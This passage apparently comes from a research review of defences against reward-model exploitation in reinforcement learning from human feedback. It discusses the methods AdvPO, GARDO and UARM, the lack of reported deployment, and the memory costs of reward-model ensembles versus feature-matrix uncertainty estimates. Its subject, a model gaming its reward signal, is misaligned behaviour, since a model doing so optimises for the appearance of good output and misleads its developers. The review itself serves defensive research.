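The research on these defences contains very little about deployed systems. Zhang and colleagues' team includes researchers at ByteDance, He and colleagues' at Kuaishou, and Pan and colleagues' at Xiaohongshu, all companies with large consumer products. Their papers present AdvPO, GARDO and UARM as research methods and don't report any use in these companies' products.

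Pan and colleagues name GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini as systems that rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. This shows that reward-model exploitation matters commercially. The papers reviewed here are not surveys of industry practice, so they do not establish whether the developers of those systems use ensembles, uncertainty penalties or diversity rewards. Companies may use such methods without publishing the details.

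The published experiments are also a poor guide to how much time and memory the defences would need in a large commercial system. Fu and Xue's timings come from a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and Zhang and colleagues list tests on models of around 70 billion parameters as future work. At that size, five full copies of a reward model would take up 700 GB, while a feature matrix for a hidden size of 8,192 would take up about 270 MB. Estimates that use a feature matrix therefore save more memory as models grow, but these studies have not shown that such estimates still detect exploitation in models that large.
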